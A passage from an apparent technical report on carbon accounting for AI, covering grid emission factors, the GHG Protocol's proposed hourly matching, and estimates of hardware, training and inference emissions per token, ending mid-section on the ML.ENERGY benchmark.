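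Emissions from producing and transporting the gas go in Category 3, whether the data-centre operator buys the gas or the electricity made from it. Leaks can make this entry large. To generate 1 TWh, the turbines in the example burn about 180,000 tonnes of gas, nearly all of it methane. If wells and pipelines leak an amount equal to 1% of that, they release 1,800 tonnes of methane. At a global warming potential of 28, this adds about 50,000 tonnes of CO2e, a tenth of what the turbines emit. Leaks from the operator's own pipes go in Scope 1.

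Grid electricity also has Category 3 emissions, which come from supplying fuel to the power stations and from generating the electricity lost in delivery. If the grid loses 50 million kilowatt-hours while delivering the data centre's 1 TWh, the operator adds 20,000 tonnes for those losses at the average factor. On-site turbines avoid nearly all of the grid losses.

### Average and marginal emission factors

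The grid factors so far are averages, calculated by dividing a grid's emissions by its output. A marginal factor measures how much emissions change when demand rises or falls slightly. On the example grid, the wind and solar plants already generate all they can, so a coal plant might supply an extra kilowatt-hour and emit 0.9 kg, more than twice the average.

The marginal factor is therefore suited to estimating how a decision, such as where to build a data centre or when to run a job, changes emissions. Accountants call such an estimate consequential. An inventory is attributional, meaning it divides existing emissions among companies. Average factors suit an inventory because the companies' shares add up to total emissions. Multiplying all 10 TWh by the average factor of 0.4 kg per kWh gives the 4 million tonnes that the plants emitted, whereas the marginal factor of 0.9 kg would give 9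 million.

Marginal factors are harder to establish for a data centre that will run for decades. At first, existing plants increase their output, which sets the operating margin. Later, investors build new plants to meet the demand, and these set the build margin. An analyst who gives equal weight to an operating margin of 0.9 kg and a build margin of 0.2 kg gets 0.55 kg per kilowatt-hour, but other weights are defensible. Respondents to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) gave their views on how to set the weights.

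In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) applied marginal emission factors to AI training. They trained a small version of BERT, a 2018 language model, for 36 hours on eight accelerators, using 37.3 kilowatt-hours. They then calculated what the job would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud, using marginal data for 2020 at five-minute intervals. It would have emitted about 7 kg of carbon dioxide in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. For a model with 6.1 billion parameters, they estimated that a full training run would emit between 21 and 78 tonnes, depending on the region.

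The time of day mattered less in most places. In the central United States, the start time changed the emissions of a six-hour job by up to 8 percent. For a job of less than half an hour, shifting the start by up to a day cut emissions by as much as 80 percent in one region where grid emissions varied widely. For an eight-day run, the same shift cut emissions by less than 1.5 percent in every region. Pausing that run whenever grid emissions were high cut its emissions by up to about 25 percent, if the developer let it take twice as long. These estimates assume perfect knowledge of future grid conditions, so for long jobs they are upper limits.

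The absolute numbers are now outdated. They also leave out some of the electricity, because Dodge and colleagues metered only the accelerators, which drew 74 percent of the power in a server they tested. The finding about regions still matters, since a provider can often choose where to train a model. Pausing is much less useful for inference, because a person is usually waiting for the answer. These results use marginal emissions factors, so a company can't enter them in its Scope 2 inventory, which requires average or contractual factors.

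### The proposal for hourly matching

GHG Protocol began revising its Scope 2 guidance in 2022. A working group of about 45 experts drafted the changes, and GHG Protocol consulted the public on them from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026. The proposal keeps both methods but makes their rules stricter.

Under the market-based method, large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The certificates would also have to pass a deliverability test, meaning they come from plants that could plausibly supply the site through a connected grid. Where no residual mix exists, companies would have to use a fossil-only factor. On the example grid, that factor would be 0.67 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the data centre with 70 percent hourly coverage would report 200,000 tonnes instead of 150,000.

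A further rule would let each customer claim only its proportional share of "standard supply service", which is clean electricity that governments fund or mandate, or that customers receive as part of default utility service. If this service made up 20 percent of local supply, the 1 TWh data centre could count 0.2 TWh as clean and would need certificates for the other 0.8 TWh to report zero emissions.

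The location-based method would also become more precise. Companies would have to use the most detailed emission factors that are free, public and credible, provided they have electricity data to match. Geographic detail would take priority over hourly detail, so a company would use an annual factor for the local grid rather than an hourly one for the whole country. Factors that include electricity imports and exports would take priority over those that count only local generation.

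Companies that lack hourly data could estimate it from a load profile, a typical pattern of use over the year. The simplest option is to spread a site's electricity use evenly over all hours, which suits an office less well than a data centre that runs around the clock. Smaller users would be exempt from hourly matching, but a data centre that uses 1 TWh a year would be very unlikely to qualify. GHG Protocol's initial analysis found that most companies reporting to CDP would be exempt, while the vast majority of electricity use would remain covered.

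The consultation drew 1,072 responses from 56 countries. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported how respondents rated the main proposals.

| Proposal | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly matching | 22% | 7% | 70% |
| Deliverability | 30% | 11% | 59% |
| Exemption from hourly matching for smaller users | 76% | 9% | 14% |
| New order of priority for location-based factors | 40% | 17% | 44% |
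| Standard supply service | 49% | 20% | 30% |

About 90 percent also supported a legacy clause that would let companies keep counting existing contracts that don't meet the new requirements. Only 12 percent of companies supported hourly matching, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026). Non-profit organisations favoured it by 49 to 45 percent and academics by 48 to 45. Among the large groups, data and software providers supported it most, with 81 percent of 21 respondents in favour.

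These percentages cover only people who chose to respond, many of whom have a financial stake in the rule. Companies would have to pay for the matching, and software firms could sell the tools for it. The results show how much resistance the rule would meet, but not whether it would reduce emissions.

### Arguments for and against hourly matching

The main argument for hourly matching is that grids have to produce electricity at almost the same moment that customers use it, so a solar farm without storage cannot power a server at midnight. In the consultation, 96 percent of supporters chose this as a reason. Under annual matching, a company can claim to use entirely renewable electricity while relying on gas or coal every night.

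Supporters also expect the rule to change what companies buy. Once certificates for solar power generated at noon can no longer cover electricity used at night, a buyer has a reason to pay for batteries, geothermal or nuclear plants, or computing that can shift to sunnier hours. In a second post on the consultation, GHG Protocol cites backing from Europe's association of grid operators and a report in which Britain's system operator found that hourly matching could encourage storage and flexible demand. Some respondents pointed to modelling by Princeton University, TU Berlin and the International Energy Agency that links hourly matching to measurable changes in grid emissions.

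Opponents fear that companies will buy less clean electricity if claiming it becomes harder. Of those who rated the proposal poorly, 87 percent shared this concern, and 86 percent worried about the burden of data, administration and audits. Many grids, especially in Africa and parts of Asia, lack hourly certificates or consistent meter data. Long-term contracts could be affected most, because a buyer can't easily predict how well a wind farm's output will match its own demand each hour. Some buyers might then switch to cheaper standalone certificates, which do less to finance new plants.

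Some critics doubt that hourly matching would make the figures more accurate. Nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant through a shared grid, even hour by hour, so a certificate would still allocate emissions by contract. This is a fair point about what the market-based figure means, but hourly matching would at least rule out physically impossible claims, such as using solar power at midnight.

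A harder problem is that the proposal doesn't require the clean electricity to come from new plants. A data centre could match every hour with output from an old nuclear station or hydroelectric dam, and the customers who previously received that power would get more of their electricity from fossil fuels. A few respondents noted that the modelling behind hourly matching combines it with requirements for deliverability and new supply, and its results may not hold for a rule that leaves out new supply. GHG Protocol acknowledges research showing that annual matching can be effective and cheaper in some circumstances.

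### The case for consequential reporting

Many critics of hourly matching would prefer companies to report how their purchases change emissions. Suppose a data-centre operator on a fairly clean grid pays for a new solar farm that generates 1 TWh a year. If the farm is on the same grid and displaces gas power that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, it avoids 400,000 tonnes a year. If it is on a distant grid and displaces coal power that emits 0.9 kg per kilowatt-hour, it avoids 900,000 tonnes. The deliverability rule would give the operator no Scope 2 credit for the distant farm, even though that farm avoids more emissions.

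WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* argues that consequential accounting would be simple and allow investment in more places, while hourly matching would cost more and have little climate impact. WattTime, a nonprofit, has an interest in the consequential method because it supplied the marginal data that Dodge and colleagues used. WattTime also calls the research against hourly matching overwhelming, which is too strong because some studies support hourly matching.

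The main weakness of consequential reporting is that it depends on what would have happened without the purchase, which nobody can observe. If another buyer would have financed the solar farm anyway, the company's purchase avoided no emissions. Marginal factors add more uncertainty, especially over the decades that a solar farm operates.

Subtracting avoided emissions from an inventory would also make it hard to interpret. A data centre with 400,000 tonnes of location-based emissions and 900,000 tonnes avoided elsewhere would report minus 500,000 tonnes, although its grid still burned fuel to run it. GHG Protocol wants companies to report such effects separately for this reason. A separate line seems better because it can credit the distant solar farm without hiding the emissions from the data centre's electricity.

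### Decisions in 2026 and after

GHG Protocol's standards board has neither adopted nor abandoned hourly matching. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, the board asked for more work on several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how corporate purchases reduce emissions. GHG Protocol published the summary on 29 July 2026 and issued minor corrections in August.

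Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reported that the working group would meet again in September to seek a compromise and would reconsider the role of consequential reporting. Tim Mohin, GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that a plurality of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard. The ratings for hourly matching and deliverability don't support his claim, though some less demanding changes got more support than opposition.

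The next step with a public date is the joint draft with ISO, due in 2027. The final rules are now due about a year later than GHG Protocol had planned, and companies would then have several years to adopt them. John Powers, a former renewables executive at Schneider Electric, told Trellis that fewer companies had signed power purchase agreements in 2026, partly because demand from data centres had raised prices and partly because buyers were waiting for the rules.

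The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that sets standards for corporate climate targets, decided sooner. It had considered requiring some large electricity users to match a growing share of their consumption by the hour. SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) explains that, under the final rules, annual matching is enough to show progress towards a target. Certain large users must still publish how well their purchases match their consumption by the hour, and companies that reach specified levels can earn voluntary recognition.

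NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) calls the lack of a mandatory phase-in a missed opportunity to increase corporate demand for low-carbon electricity. The reporting requirement could still have some effect, because the data centre in the solar example would have to publish its 33 percent hourly coverage alongside its claim of full annual coverage.

Other parts of SBTi's standard are stricter than GHG Protocol's proposal. Besides being deliverable, clean electricity must generally come from projects no more than 15 years old, with exceptions for some existing contracts. SBTi also bases the required pace of emission cuts on the location-based inventory, so certificates can't lower the starting point.

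SBTi normally lets companies choose between cutting emissions and raising their share of low-carbon electricity. It requires companies with rapidly growing electricity demand to cut emissions, because data centre operators could otherwise buy a larger share of clean power while their emissions continued to rise. These companies can still use certificates and power purchase agreements to show progress, so a company could meet its target while its location-based emissions grow.

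Some companies are adopting hourly tracking before any rule requires it. Stauffer (2026) reports in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* that Google tracks its clean energy by the hour with granular certificates, which record when a plant generated the electricity.

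## Counting hardware, buildings and training runs

Inference electricity is assigned to the requests that use it, but servers, buildings and training runs cause emissions before the model handles any requests. An accountant has to decide how many years or tokens to spread these emissions over. Published per-token estimates for hardware differ by a factor of about five, and plausible assumptions for training can give results that differ by a factor of a hundred.

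### Google's study of its own chips

The fullest public account of an AI chip's emissions covers Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which the company uses to train and run its models. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) assessed five versions that Google put into service between 2020 and 2024. They calculated emissions per working machine, which contains four or eight TPUs and the host server that feeds them data.

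Schneider and colleagues assessed emissions from mining to disposal, including manufacturing, transport, a share of the data-centre building, and electricity, including for cooling. They left out racks, network equipment, separate storage, grid losses and the emissions from supplying fuel to power stations. They assumed that a machine works for six years, and they spread the building's emissions over twenty years.

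For manufacturing, the study combined Google's chip designs and supplier data with a detailed model of a chip factory. For electricity, it averaged a month of Google's five-minute power readings from its machines and extended the result to six years. Using the chips' rated power instead would have overstated their electricity use, because it was two to six times their average draw.

The newest of the five chips, TPU v6e, has embodied emissions of 692 kg of CO2e. The TPU itself accounts for 323 kg, its share of the host server for 260 kg and its share of the building for 109 kg. Over six years, the chip uses about 15,700 kilowatt-hours, including its share of the electricity used by the host and for cooling. The embodied share of its lifetime emissions depends on the emission factor for that electricity.

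| Electricity accounting | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Operational emissions per chip | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 5,759 kg | 11% |
| Hourly and local matching | 212 | 3,305 kg | 17% |
| Market-based, annual matching | 135 | 2,141 kg | 24% |
| Hourly matching with 90% clean power (hypothetical) | 31 | 509 kg | 58% |

Across the five chips, embodied emissions make up 9 to 11 percent of the total by the location-based method and 20 to 26 percent by the market-based method. The building accounts for about 2 percent by the first method and 4 percent by the second. When a company buys more clean power, its embodied share rises even if its suppliers emit no more than before, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

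Manufacturing emissions per chip rose by 80 percent from TPU v4i to v6e, mainly because Google tripled the memory in the host server. But the newer chips do far more work, and total emissions per billion billion operations fell from 460 grams to 156 in four years by the market-based method. Schneider and colleagues adjusted these figures for how busy the chips were, since an idle machine still draws about 60 percent of its average power.

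Emissions may fall less on a particular job than across a whole fleet. From TPU v5e to v6e, emissions per operation fell by 61 percent across Google's fleet. When Schneider and colleagues ran two training jobs on both chips, emissions per training step fell by 39 percent in one and 27 percent in the other. The researchers all worked for Google, which keeps some inputs confidential, such as the size of its newer chips, so outsiders can't recompute the manufacturing figures.

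### Server makers' figures and the hardware behind a token

Most developers use servers with Nvidia accelerators, and the main public data on these servers' emissions are manufacturers' product carbon footprints. Llopis-Garcia collected four footprints from Dell, with manufacturing emissions of 2,872 to 4,241 kg per server and transport emissions of 427 to 712 kg. Dell left the accelerator fields blank, so Llopis-Garcia inferred that each server holds eight. The resulting central estimate is 3,972 kg per server, including transport.

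Nvidia gives 164 kg for one H100 card, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. Eight cards would account for 1,312 kg, less than half of Dell's lowest manufacturing figure. The rest comes from processors, memory, circuit boards, cooling parts and the case. An estimate that counts only the accelerators will therefore miss much of the server's manufacturing emissions.

To spread a server's emissions over the tokens it serves, Llopis-Garcia uses this formula:

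embodied emissions per token = server footprint ÷ (service life × share of time in use × tokens per second)

If the server is busy 75 percent of the time, it works for 118 million of the about 158 million seconds in its five-year life. With a mid-sized model it produces 10,044 tokens per second, or 1.19 trillion over its life. Dividing 3,972 kg by that number gives 3.3 grams of CO2e per million tokens. The token count includes the work of reading the input, converted into an equivalent number of output tokens.

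Embodied emissions are 0.9 grams for a small model and 12.8 grams for a large one, because the same server produces fewer tokens with a larger model. Shortening the server's life from five years to four raises each result by 25 percent. The token speeds come from tests under favourable conditions, so a server in ordinary use may well produce fewer tokens and have higher embodied emissions per token.

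*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes a default of 17 grams per million tokens, five times Llopis-Garcia's figure for a mid-sized model, even though it counts only the card, at 164 kg. The default is higher because it assumes each accelerator processes 2.4 billion tokens a year, while Llopis-Garcia's speeds imply about 30 billion. Closing this gap requires data on how many tokens the servers process, and better manufacturing data would do little to help.

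Llopis-Garcia estimates that hardware accounts for 2.8 percent of the emissions from serving a mid-sized model on an average grid, and the building for 1.3 percent. Google's embodied share is higher mainly because its machines use less power. Making and transporting an eight-chip TPU v5e machine emits about 2.7 tonnes of CO2e, compared with 4 tonnes for the Nvidia server. But the TPU machine averages 1.2 kilowatts, while the Nvidia server draws 6 to 7 kilowatts when busy.

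Hardware's share of emissions also depends on the grid. In Quebec, where hydroelectric dams generate most of the electricity, hardware would account for about 30 percent under Llopis-Garcia's method. A life-cycle assessment by Mistral, a French developer, falls between these extremes, with 11 percent of emissions from hardware, less than 1 percent from building data centres and 85.5 percent from running the servers for training and inference. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces these figures on his blog.

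### The year of purchase and the years of use

Under Scope 3 Category 2, a company reports all the emissions from making its servers in the year it buys them, which is close to when the factories released the gases. If the company depreciated those emissions over several years instead, a server built in 2026 would still add to its reported emissions in 2030. But the rule also means that reported emissions change with how many servers the company buys each year rather than how much it uses them.

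Suppose an operator buys 1,000 servers in its first year and doubles its purchases every year. Each server causes 4 tonnes of emissions and lasts five years. In the fifth year, the operator buys 16,000 servers and reports 64,000 tonnes, although spreading the emissions over the servers' lives would give 24,800. If it buys none in the sixth year, it reports zero, although 30,000 servers are still running.

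Google's accounts show this effect. Hardware manufacturing caused about 32 percent of Google's reported emissions in 2023, but about 25 percent of the life-cycle emissions that Schneider and colleagues calculated for TPUs using the market-based method. They attribute most of the gap to the reporting rule, since only a sixth of a machine's life and a twentieth of a building's fall in the first year. Google's inventory also includes offices and consumer devices. A company's Category 2 figure is therefore a poor guide to the hardware emissions behind each answer, especially while the company is expanding.

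Llopis-Garcia argues that the rule governs only the buyer's own inventory, so a cloud provider can still give its customers an amortised figure.

### Disclosed training runs

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), shows how much a training emissions figure depends on its accounting boundary. A research collaboration released the model in 2022. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, gives BLOOM's training emissions under four successively wider boundaries.

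| What the figure includes | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Accelerators computing in the final run | 24.7 |
| The same, plus idle machines and infrastructure | 39.3 |
| The same, plus making the hardware | 50.5 |
| The whole project, with experiments, failed runs and evaluation | 123.8 |

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* attributes a rough doubling of BLOOM's training figure to embodied emissions, but idle machines and infrastructure added more than the hardware did. The final run caused 41 percent of the project's emissions, based on the numbers in the table. Bashir and colleagues put the share at 37 percent, probably using a narrower measure.

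BLOOM's figures were low partly because its developers trained it in France, on a grid that emitted 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model of similar size, on a grid that emitted 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, and Bashir and colleagues put GPT-3's training emissions at 502 tonnes. The difference between the grids explains most of the gap in emissions between the two models.

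Meta's location-based figures for training the three Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, are 420 tonnes for the version with 8 billion parameters, 2,040 for 70 billion and 8,930 for 405 billion, or 11,390 tonnes in total. Its market-based total is zero because the company covers its electricity use with purchases of renewable power. Neither total includes hardware manufacturing or the electricity that the rest of the server uses, which Llopis-Garcia estimates at about half of what the accelerators draw.

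*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives the same 11,390 tonnes for one later model, Llama 3.3, alongside 7 million accelerator-hours. At 700 watts per accelerator, that is 4.9 million kilowatt-hours. The grid would have to emit 2.3 kg per kilowatt-hour to produce that total, more than twice as much as a coal plant, so the figure almost certainly covers the three earlier models.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published unusually broad accounts of its OLMo models' emissions. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld and colleagues (2024) estimated that the main training runs for its first 7-billion-parameter models used 239 megawatt-hours and emitted about 70 tonnes. They called this a lower bound because it left out debugging, hyperparameter tuning and downtime.

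Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) also counted this development work in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They studied a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters, trained on 1.7 to 5.6 trillion tokens of text. They reported 493 tonnes of carbon emissions for the series, and Bashir and colleagues attributed about half of that to the final training runs.

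For the newer Olmo 3 models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports emissions of about 4,251 tonnes, including data generation and hardware manufacturing. Development accounted for 2,757 tonnes, or 65 percent. The total is more than eight times that of the earlier series, which the paper attributes to larger models and a more complex development process.

The final run can be a much smaller part of the work when a team builds something unfamiliar. It accounted for only 4 percent of the total for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. Bashir and colleagues suggest that a whole project uses two to three times as much computing as its final run when the design is well understood, and up to 25 times as much when the design is new. These multipliers are rough guides at best because they are based on so few projects.

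### Spreading a training run over tokens

A figure per token needs an estimate of how much people will use the model:

training emissions per token = training emissions ÷ (days in service × tokens served per day)

Llopis-Garcia assumes a service life of one year, the minimum that two large hosting platforms promise for many models. The daily volume is based on OpenAI's October 2025 statement that its coding model GPT-5-Codex had served more than 40 trillion tokens in three weeks, or about 1.9 trillion a day and 695 trillion a year. Dividing the 8,930 tonnes for the largest Llama 3.1 model by the yearly total gives 12.8 grams per million tokens. The 2,040 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter version give 2.9 grams.

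This calculation divides Meta's training emissions by OpenAI's usage, and Llopis-Garcia acknowledges that the largest Llama model never served nearly as many tokens. The usage figure also covers only the first weeks of a fast-growing product. OpenAI didn't say whether the figure includes both input and output, or text stored from earlier requests. No other developer had disclosed usage for a single model, so any alternative would also have been a guess.

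The table shows the result, in grams of CO2e per million tokens, for different lifetime volumes. The last column is for a training run that uses 200,000 megawatt-hours at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is about the size of the largest run that Bashir and colleagues cite.

| Tokens over the model's life | 2,040 tonnes (Llama 3.1 70B) | 8,930 tonnes (Llama 3.1 405B) | 80,000 tonnes (very large run) |
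|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 204 | 893 | 8,000 |
| 100 trillion | 20 | 89 | 800 |
| 695 trillion | 2.9 | 12.8 | 115 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.0 | 8.9 | 80 |

Differences in how long models stay in service explain little of this range. Among the retired models that Bashir and colleagues list, Claude 2 lasted about 13 months and GPT-4 about 25. The number of daily requests varies far more. For a model whose final training run used 45,000 megawatt-hours, they calculate that training would make up 94 percent of emissions at 10 million requests a day and 6 percent at 2.5 billion. Including development and hardware raises those shares to 99 and 25 percent.

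They recommend starting with a cautious forecast, revising it as usage data come in and making a final correction when the developer withdraws the model. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 tonnes over an expected 100 trillion tokens, or 100 grams per million tokens, but retires the model after 60 trillion. Its customers have accounted for only 6,000 tonnes. To allocate the remaining 4,000, the developer would have to raise the figure to 167 grams and tell customers that their earlier inventories were too low.

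The final correction won't work for open-weight models, because nobody can observe their total use. Updates complicate the calculation for any model, because a developer can either treat each round of further training as a new model with its own account, or add the emissions to the old account and spread them over future tokens. Bashir and colleagues found no standard that settles the choice.

### Why estimates of training's share disagree

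In *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the carbon-accounting software company Watershed attributes 32 to 56 percent of the footprint in its main example to training. Llopis-Garcia's factors imply a training share of only 5 to 9 percent on an average grid, depending on model size.

Watershed's example is a hypothetical financial firm that uses 17.6 billion tokens a year. The framework spreads 10,000 tonnes of training emissions over 100 trillion tokens, or 100 grams per million tokens, so the firm's share is 1.8 tonnes. That is about a third of the firm's total of 5.4 tonnes under location-based electricity accounting. It is more than half of the lowest estimate, 3.2 tonnes, which uses Google's published figures and market-based electricity accounting.

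Both ends of the range use the same training emissions and the same 100 trillion tokens, so the range comes only from different estimates of everything else. Bistline, in *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, Watershed's own summary, instead attributes it to assumptions about lifetime use and the electricity for training. In the framework, training's share falls from 83 percent to 5 percent when the lifetime volume rises from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

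Most of the disagreement with Llopis-Garcia comes from this assumption. Recalculating the financial firm's share of training with 695 trillion tokens lowers it from 1.8 tonnes to 0.25 tonnes, about 6 percent of the total. Llopis-Garcia also starts from a smaller training run for mid-sized models.

Watershed's assumed 100 trillion tokens is what 100 million people would use if each sent two or three 500-token requests a day for two years. GPT-5-Codex would have passed that total in less than eight weeks at its early rate, so the assumption looks too low for a very popular model. But training runs have grown too. The very large run in the table, spread over 695 trillion tokens, comes to 115 grams per million tokens, slightly more than Watershed's default. Llopis-Garcia's low share is plausible for a heavily used model of Llama's size, but it may not hold for the largest models.

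### Should users carry the cost of development?

Both estimates count only final training runs, which make up a small part of developers' spending on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

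The Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimated the number of operations in each final training run, converted it into hours of chip time and multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price. The results are uncertain. For example, leaving the Hailuo video models out of MiniMax's final runs lowers its share to 12.2 percent.

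Spending is also an imperfect guide to emissions. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but uses less electricity. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the electricity than of the spending. Even so, an emission factor that includes only the final run probably omits most of the emissions from developing a model.

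The main reason to assign users the emissions from work outside the final training run is that the model wouldn't exist without it. Life-cycle standards let an analyst exclude only minor processes, and Bashir and colleagues give 1 percent of energy or mass as a typical limit. In the projects they examined, work outside the final run used 50 to 96 percent of the energy, so by that test a life-cycle figure should include it.

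Llopis-Garcia objects that this research can't be attributed to any single model. An experiment may improve three later models or none, and a failed project may teach a developer something it uses years later. Developers also don't disclose enough to calculate a given closed model's share, so an accountant has to apply a ratio for a whole company or industry. These are good reasons to doubt the precision of any figure, but they don't justify setting it to zero.

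Emissions from developing a model have already happened, so a customer can't reduce them by using the model less. This is another possible objection to counting them, but the same is true of emissions from making the servers, which a cradle-to-gate figure has to include. Customers' payments also help to fund the next round of research. When choosing between existing models today, however, past development is irrelevant, and the emissions from inference are the better guide.

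When a per-token figure leaves out development, those emissions are missing only from customers' figures. The developer's own inventory should still include all the electricity used for research, in Scope 2 or Category 1, counted in full in the year the developer used it rather than amortised.

Llopis-Garcia estimates emissions from development by multiplying the energy used to serve a model by a ratio. The lowest ratio, 0.67, comes from a breakdown of energy use that Google published in 2022. The highest, 2.5, comes from Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's 2024 spending. For a mid-sized model on an average grid, these ratios give roughly 21 to 78 grams per million tokens, compared with 2.9 for the final training run alone.

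On that basis, development would account for 37 to 69 percent of the total, which overlaps with Watershed's 32 to 56 percent. The overlap is partly a coincidence, because Watershed spreads one final run over relatively few tokens, while Llopis-Garcia's ratios cover all development. Even so, the overlap suggests that 5 to 9 percent is far too low a share for producing a model.

Both methods list training or development on a separate line, which seems the best treatment for now. A customer can then see the full estimate without mixing an uncertain allocation into the inference figure. If a developer later discloses better data, the customer can replace only that line.

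No convention has settled how to count training emissions when one model builds on another. If thousands of companies adapt the same open-weight model and each reports all the emissions from training it, they will count the same run thousands of times. If none does, the run will appear in no user's footprint. Bashir and colleagues list three options: only the original developer reports the run, the developer publishes a share for each download or request, or each user declares a fraction and explains it.

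In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes attributing the emissions from generating those answers to the smaller model, and the emissions from training the larger model only to the larger model. It compares this to recycled aluminium, which is assigned the emissions from reprocessing but not those from the original smelting. The rule would encourage developers to distil models, which saves computing. It would also give a small model a low training figure even if its developer had trained the large model mainly to produce the small one.

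## Measuring the energy of a model in use

Running a widely used model can consume more electricity within months than training it did. If training takes 20 gigawatt-hours and the finished model uses 100 megawatt-hours a day, its use will have consumed as much electricity as its training after 200 days.

### Inference's share of AI computing

Estimates of inference's share depend heavily on what counts as training. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at 4.1 billion dollars on training and 2.7 billion on inference, which makes inference about 40 percent of the total for the two. The training figure comes from press reports. Epoch AI inferred the inference figure from Anthropic's projected revenue and gross margin, assuming that all of Anthropic's direct costs were for inference.

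Inference accounted for a smaller share of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024, at 29 percent, based on the development ratio of 2.5 that Llopis-Garcia takes from Epoch AI. But Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing, so inference cost about four times as much as those runs. The comparison between inference and training therefore depends on whether training includes experiments and unreleased models.

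These are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of electricity. The only energy figure from a developer's own records is Google's 2022 breakdown, which attributes about 60 percent of energy use to inference. It predates ChatGPT, so it's a poor guide to how companies use their machines today.

None of these figures covers AI computing worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Many of the remaining users probably run models they didn't train, which would raise inference's share. Kim and colleagues repeat an estimate of over 90 percent, which may be right for some companies, but the leading developers' spending doesn't support it.

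There is better evidence that inference is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure what the installed chips could do, so actual use may have grown more or less.

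### From the chip to the building

Researchers can measure how much electricity an accelerator uses per token, but a data centre uses more than its accelerators do. Llopis-Garcia accounts for the rest with three multipliers:

electricity per token = accelerator energy per output token × rest of the server × idle capacity × PUE

The first multiplier adds the energy used by the server's processors, memory, fans and power supplies. The second adds the energy used by machines that the provider keeps switched on for sudden demand or breakdowns, and PUE adds cooling and power losses. For a mid-sized model, the accelerators use 0.4285 joules per output token, or 0.119 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens, before the multipliers.

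| What the figure includes | Multiplier | kWh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | – | 0.119 |
| Whole server | 1.50 | 0.179 |
| Idle capacity | 1.10 | 0.196 |
| Cooling and power losses | 1.20 | 0.236 |

A million tokens cause 9 grams of CO2e emissions on Sweden's grid, at 38 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 118 grams on Singapore's, at 501 grams per kilowatt-hour. Both grid factors include the emissions from supplying fuel to power stations. The results exclude emissions from manufacturing the servers and training the model.

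Model size matters about as much as the grid.

| Model size | Joules per token, accelerators only | kWh per million tokens, whole site | Grams of CO2e, Sweden | Grams of CO2e, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.131 | 0.072 | 3 | 36 |
| Mid-sized | 0.429 | 0.236 | 9 | 118 |
| Largest | 1.596 | 0.878 | 34 | 440 |

Each row is an average for a few open-weight models on Nvidia's H100 accelerators. The row for the largest models covers only three. One of them used 67 percent less energy than the average, and another used 55 percent more.

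The evidence for the multipliers varies in quality. The server multiplier of 1.50 comes from a metered machine with eight accelerators, and other sources give 1.43 to 1.88. The idle multiplier comes from Google's study of its own service. Llopis-Garcia chose the PUE of 1.20, which is slightly above the 1.09 to 1.17 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft report for their fleets and below the 1.56 average in a 2024 industry survey. If all three multipliers had their highest plausible values, the mid-sized model would use 0.389 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, 65 percent more than estimated.

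The starting figure in joules is less certain than the multipliers. Llopis-Garcia uses the most efficient setup that still gives each user at least 20 tokens per second, because a provider that wants to keep costs down would choose it. Averaging all tested setups that meet this minimum speed gives 0.679 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, almost three times as much. A real service probably falls between the two, but no provider has published the data to check this.

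### What ML.ENERGY measures

The figures for joules per token come from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark maintained by researchers at the University of Michigan. They load an open-weight model onto Nvidia accelerators, send it a large set of requests and record how much energy the accelerators use. The measurement excludes other processors, cooling and idle machines.

A server handles many requests at once, so it isn't obvious how much of its energy belongs to each. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) solves this by using only the period when the server is handling as many requests as its settings allow:

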